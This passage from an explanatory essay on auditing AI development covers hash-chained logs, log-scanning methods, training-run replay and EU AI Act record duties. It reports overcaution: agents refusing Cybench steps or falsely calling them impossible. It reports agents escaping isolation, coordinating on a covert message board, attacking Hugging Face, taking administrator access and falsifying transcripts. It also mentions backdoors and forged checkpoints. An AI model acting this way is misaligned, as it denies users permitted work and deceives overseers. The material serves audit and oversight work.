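If the developer sent the final fingerprint, 06, to an auditor on the day of the third run, the auditor can detect either change. A two-digit fingerprint could easily match another log's by chance, but real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce fingerprints so long that finding a second log with the same one is practically impossible.

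The auditor has to receive the log's fingerprint before anyone alters an entry, because a developer who holds the only copy of the log can edit an entry and recompute everything after it. An append-only log, which lets software add entries but not alter old ones, makes such editing harder, as long as the developer and the agent can't switch off the restriction.

However, none of this proves that the log was complete. If the developer never logged the second run, the log would contain 71 and 79, its final fingerprint would be 76, and every check would pass. A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. An agent that writes its own log could record a test it never ran, so it is better for the scaffold, or preferably a separate machine, to write the entries.

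An auditor looking for missing runs needs another record of the same activity. A cloud provider's bill shows how much computing the developer paid for, and a model provider can count the calls an agent made. An outside party could also issue a number before each run starts. If it has issued 200 numbers and the developer supplies 40 logs, the auditor knows to ask about the other 160. Runs on hardware that the auditor doesn't know about would still go undetected.

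### From a question to a finding

A complete log may still be far too long for anyone to read. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a procedure based on practice at the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations:

1. State the purpose of the analysis, and learn how the runs were set up.
2. Put the logs in a searchable database, and deal with incomplete runs.
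3. Read a varied sample, such as passes and failures, long and short runs, and suspiciously quick successes.
4. Turn the general question into specific signs to look for.
5. Build a scanner, which can be a simple text search or a language model, to find those signs in all the logs.
6. Compare the scanner's verdicts with labels from people.
7. Analyse and report the results, or act on what the scanner flags.

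The second step needs particular care in an audit. Discarding incomplete runs may be reasonable when evaluating how well an agent performs under normal conditions, but it would hide how many attempts the developer abandoned.

The paper's worked example starts with agents that scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security exercises. The researchers read some of the logs to find out whether the scores reflected the agents' ability, and found agents that declined important steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway.

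The researchers first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed those phrased differently. They then had a language model sort each run into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never tries). Early on, the model sometimes continued the security exercise instead of grading the run, so the researchers made its instructions clearer.

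The scanner chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 labelled samples. While reviewing the results, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the exercise was impossible. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and reran the scanner on the labelled set.

I would treat the 99.0% as provisional. One researcher supplied the labels, and a scanner adjusted after a look at its test cases should be tested again on new cases. The paper is also unclear about what it tested. It names GPT-5 as the scanner but attributes the score to Claude Sonnet 4, and it describes the labelled set as 25% of a database of 1,247 runs, which would be about 312 runs, not 400.

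People also have to label some of the runs that the scanner did not flag, to estimate how many refusals it missed. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 1,000 runs as refusals, and a reviewer confirms 45 of them, or 90%. If the reviewer then reads 100 of the other 950 runs and finds four more refusals, the scanner has probably missed about 38 in total. It would then have caught only 45 of 83, or 54%.

Dubois and colleagues recommend repeating the validation whenever someone changes the scanner's model. They don't know how large the labelled set should be or how quickly scanners get worse as logs get longer. Both gaps matter for audits of agents that run for days.

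### An audit of 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, examine records at its offices for six days in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the evidence and its limits in unusual detail.

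They had two main sources. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from a shared software store that the agents had used as an unauthorised message board. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with the agents' unedited written reasoning.

| Conclusion | How certain it is |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | The records cover most of the activity, but not all of it |
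| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and were less interested in stealing answers | An interpretation of the agents' messages and reasoning, which the investigators say "seemed" to be the motive |
| About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | A small share of the activity may have come from other models |
| Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts | Probably an undercount; all the cases found were small tests |
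| No agent managed to delete messages or rewrite its earlier transcript | The investigators saw no success but could not rule it out |

The first set of transcripts was much less complete. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. Selecting transcripts this way would make participation in the attack look more common than it was. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the message board and added 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

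Wijk and colleagues then tested how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had gaps, though, so the dataset held only a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. They could run this check because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

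The integrity of the message records is harder to establish. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages, and OpenAI didn't make the copy until July 20. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed much, because they saw no successful attempt to alter the records and little reason for agents to try. This part of the audit could have had stronger evidence if someone outside that system had held fingerprints of the records, taken at regular intervals.

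The investigators also had too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. For one draft chart, the model missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. It also invented differences between two sets of transcripts and tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was analyzing.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found no case where it lied to them, but they could not rule this out. They say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

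OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, except where they note it. They could not run the research model themselves. They accepted no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that they considered how their report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators.

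The agreed questions left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full investigations to cover both and accepts that these investigations could take weeks or months.

### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

An auditor may want to confirm that the developer trained a model on the declared data. Repeating the whole run would take about as much compute as the original. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a method that takes less compute, in which the developer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The auditor picks some segments, retrains each from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint.

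The method was meant to establish who had trained a model, so it only had to stop forgeries that took less computing than honest training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) aims to verify which data the developer used. This is harder because a developer with something to hide might use more computing on a forgery than on training.

They measure the mismatch on a segment as

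error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W₁ is the developer's next checkpoint, and Ŵ is the auditor's result. The double bars mean distance. If W₁ and Ŵ are each 10 units from W₀ and 0.2 apart, the error is 0.02. If they are 6 apart, the error is 0.6, and the auditor has good reason to doubt the record.

Choi and colleagues add a test that needs no retraining. A model fits data it has just seen unusually well, and the effect fades as training continues, so an auditor can check whether the model's fit to the declared data jumps at the right checkpoint. Their methods can add as little as 1.3% to the run's compute. They work best when a developer has skipped a substantial share of the declared data, and they are likely to miss a few examples added beyond it.

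Both proposals are now mainly of historical interest. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes forged checkpoints so close together that every step falls within the auditor's tolerance. Choi and colleagues reported that their tests caught every attack published by then, but they did not claim to have proved the method secure.

Other statistical checks have also performed poorly. One scheme relied on the largest jump between checkpoints being smaller in an honest record than in a forged one. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) reports an honest record scoring 0.021 and a forgery scoring 0.019, so the forgery looked more honest. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both resistance to forgery and use on very large models as unsolved. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data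 Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a successful forgery could let a developer deny having trained on particular examples.

Auditors needed a tolerance because honest reruns rarely match exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) makes this point about checking a GPU's computations on an ordinary processor. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the small differences grow over a long training run.

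Newer systems remove the differences between repeated runs. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained using software that fixes the order of every sum, the random numbers and the order of the data. According to the paper, anyone can repeat a training step on one ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits, even on a different make of chip. An auditor can then require an exact match, which leaves no tolerance within which a forgery could go undetected.

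*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies exact replay to fine-tuning that a customer pays another company to do. On two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, all 1,800 replayed steps matched the sealed records exactly. Training took 9–11% longer in these runs and 13.2% longer in a separate benchmark of the 7-billion-parameter model.

Exact replay still leaves the auditor with a sampling problem. If the auditor checks each step with probability p and k steps are false, then

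chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An auditor who checks 5% of steps has a 92% chance of catching a developer who falsified 50 steps, a 40% chance if the developer falsified 10, and a 5% chance if the developer falsified one. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), checking 5% of a run took 6.1% of the training time, and the only attack that had any success falsified part of the run.

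Even a few false steps can do harm. Donaghy and colleagues note that a developer can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, with only a few training examples. They propose that many volunteers each check different steps until together they have covered the whole run. This could work for a public model that attracts enough volunteers, but a company with a secret model couldn't use it.

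*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines replay with a hash chain. Its software takes a fingerprint of the model and data at every update, signs it and adds it to the chain, then replays randomly chosen updates as training continues. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to running time and 11% to memory use.

Its guarantee depends on a component that signs the chain. In the fast version, the component is disguised software on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter it. This is a strong assumption, because the developer controls the hardware and has a motive to cheat.

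Exact replay has made checking a training run much more reliable than it was in 2023, at least for models of up to about 8 billion parameters. These results don't cover the largest commercial models, which are harder to check. A valid record of one run also doesn't show how many other runs the developer discarded or whether the data suited the purpose, so the hospital model that used late information would pass all of these checks.

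### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of these records, but it doesn't ask for a full development trace.

| Part of the Act | Who it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems | Documents on how they developed the system, their main design choices, the data, the computing resources and the tests, with signed and dated test reports | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
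| Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | A system that automatically logs events while in use, so that people can trace risks and major changes | The same dates |
| Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Documents on the model's design, training process, data, computing and energy use; for the models with the greatest risks, also evaluations and adversarial testing | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

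The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with its Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay doesn't affect the dates for Annex XI.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers what a system does in use, so a hiring program would have to log its operation but not the commands a coding agent ran to build it. Annex IV is more relevant to development traces because it requires providers to document the steps and reasoning behind the design, but it doesn't explicitly require them to keep abandoned runs, an agent's full trajectory or a hash-protected log.

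Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after a high-risk system goes on the market, but they generally have to keep its automatic logs for only six months. Someone investigating an accident a year later might therefore have the documentation but no record of what the system did.

The Act's high-risk duties depend on a system's purpose, so a coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it writes software. The same agent could write a program for ranking job applicants, which is subject to those duties, or a game that isn't. A company that waits to learn the purpose before deciding whether to keep the trace may already have deleted it.

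### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

A full trace can contain customers' data, passwords and a company's unpublished code. The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* limits this exposure by storing only hashes of prompts and responses unless a user asks for the full text. An auditor can then confirm that a text someone supplies is the original. But the text can't be recovered from its hash, so if nobody kept it, the auditor can't search it for signs of a fault. Hashing also gives little protection to short, predictable entries, because anyone with the hashes can hash likely guesses and compare the results.

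A company can instead let auditors read the records on its premises, as OpenAI did. The auditors see much more than the public, but readers have to trust their account and accept some redactions. Any journal that adopted Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's proposal to require logs would need a similar arrangement for work on private data.

Cryptography can be used to prove facts about a training run without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting model and the settings, along with a mathematical proof that the training followed them. Liu and Sharma consider such proofs usually too slow for practical use. The example they cite takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and current language models are hundreds or thousands of times as large.

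The storage a trace needs depends on its type. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand checkpoints would need about 14 terabytes, plus any other data needed to restart training. Keeping fewer checkpoints saves space but makes each replayed segment longer. An agent's trajectory is mostly text, and even a million tokens take up only a few megabytes.

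For coding agents, storage is therefore a weak reason to discard failed runs. Privacy is a better reason, and so is the cost of reading everything, as the $400,000 bill for six days of analysis suggests. But a company can keep the logs, restrict access to them, and pay to have them read only if something goes wrong.

Wang and colleagues suggest testing which records are worth keeping by removing one type at a time and checking whether an analysis still reaches the right result. Until someone has done this for a given kind of audit, it makes sense to prioritize records that nobody can recreate, such as a model's exact outputs, the replies of outside services, and web pages as the agent read them. Public libraries are a lower priority because a developer can usually download them again.
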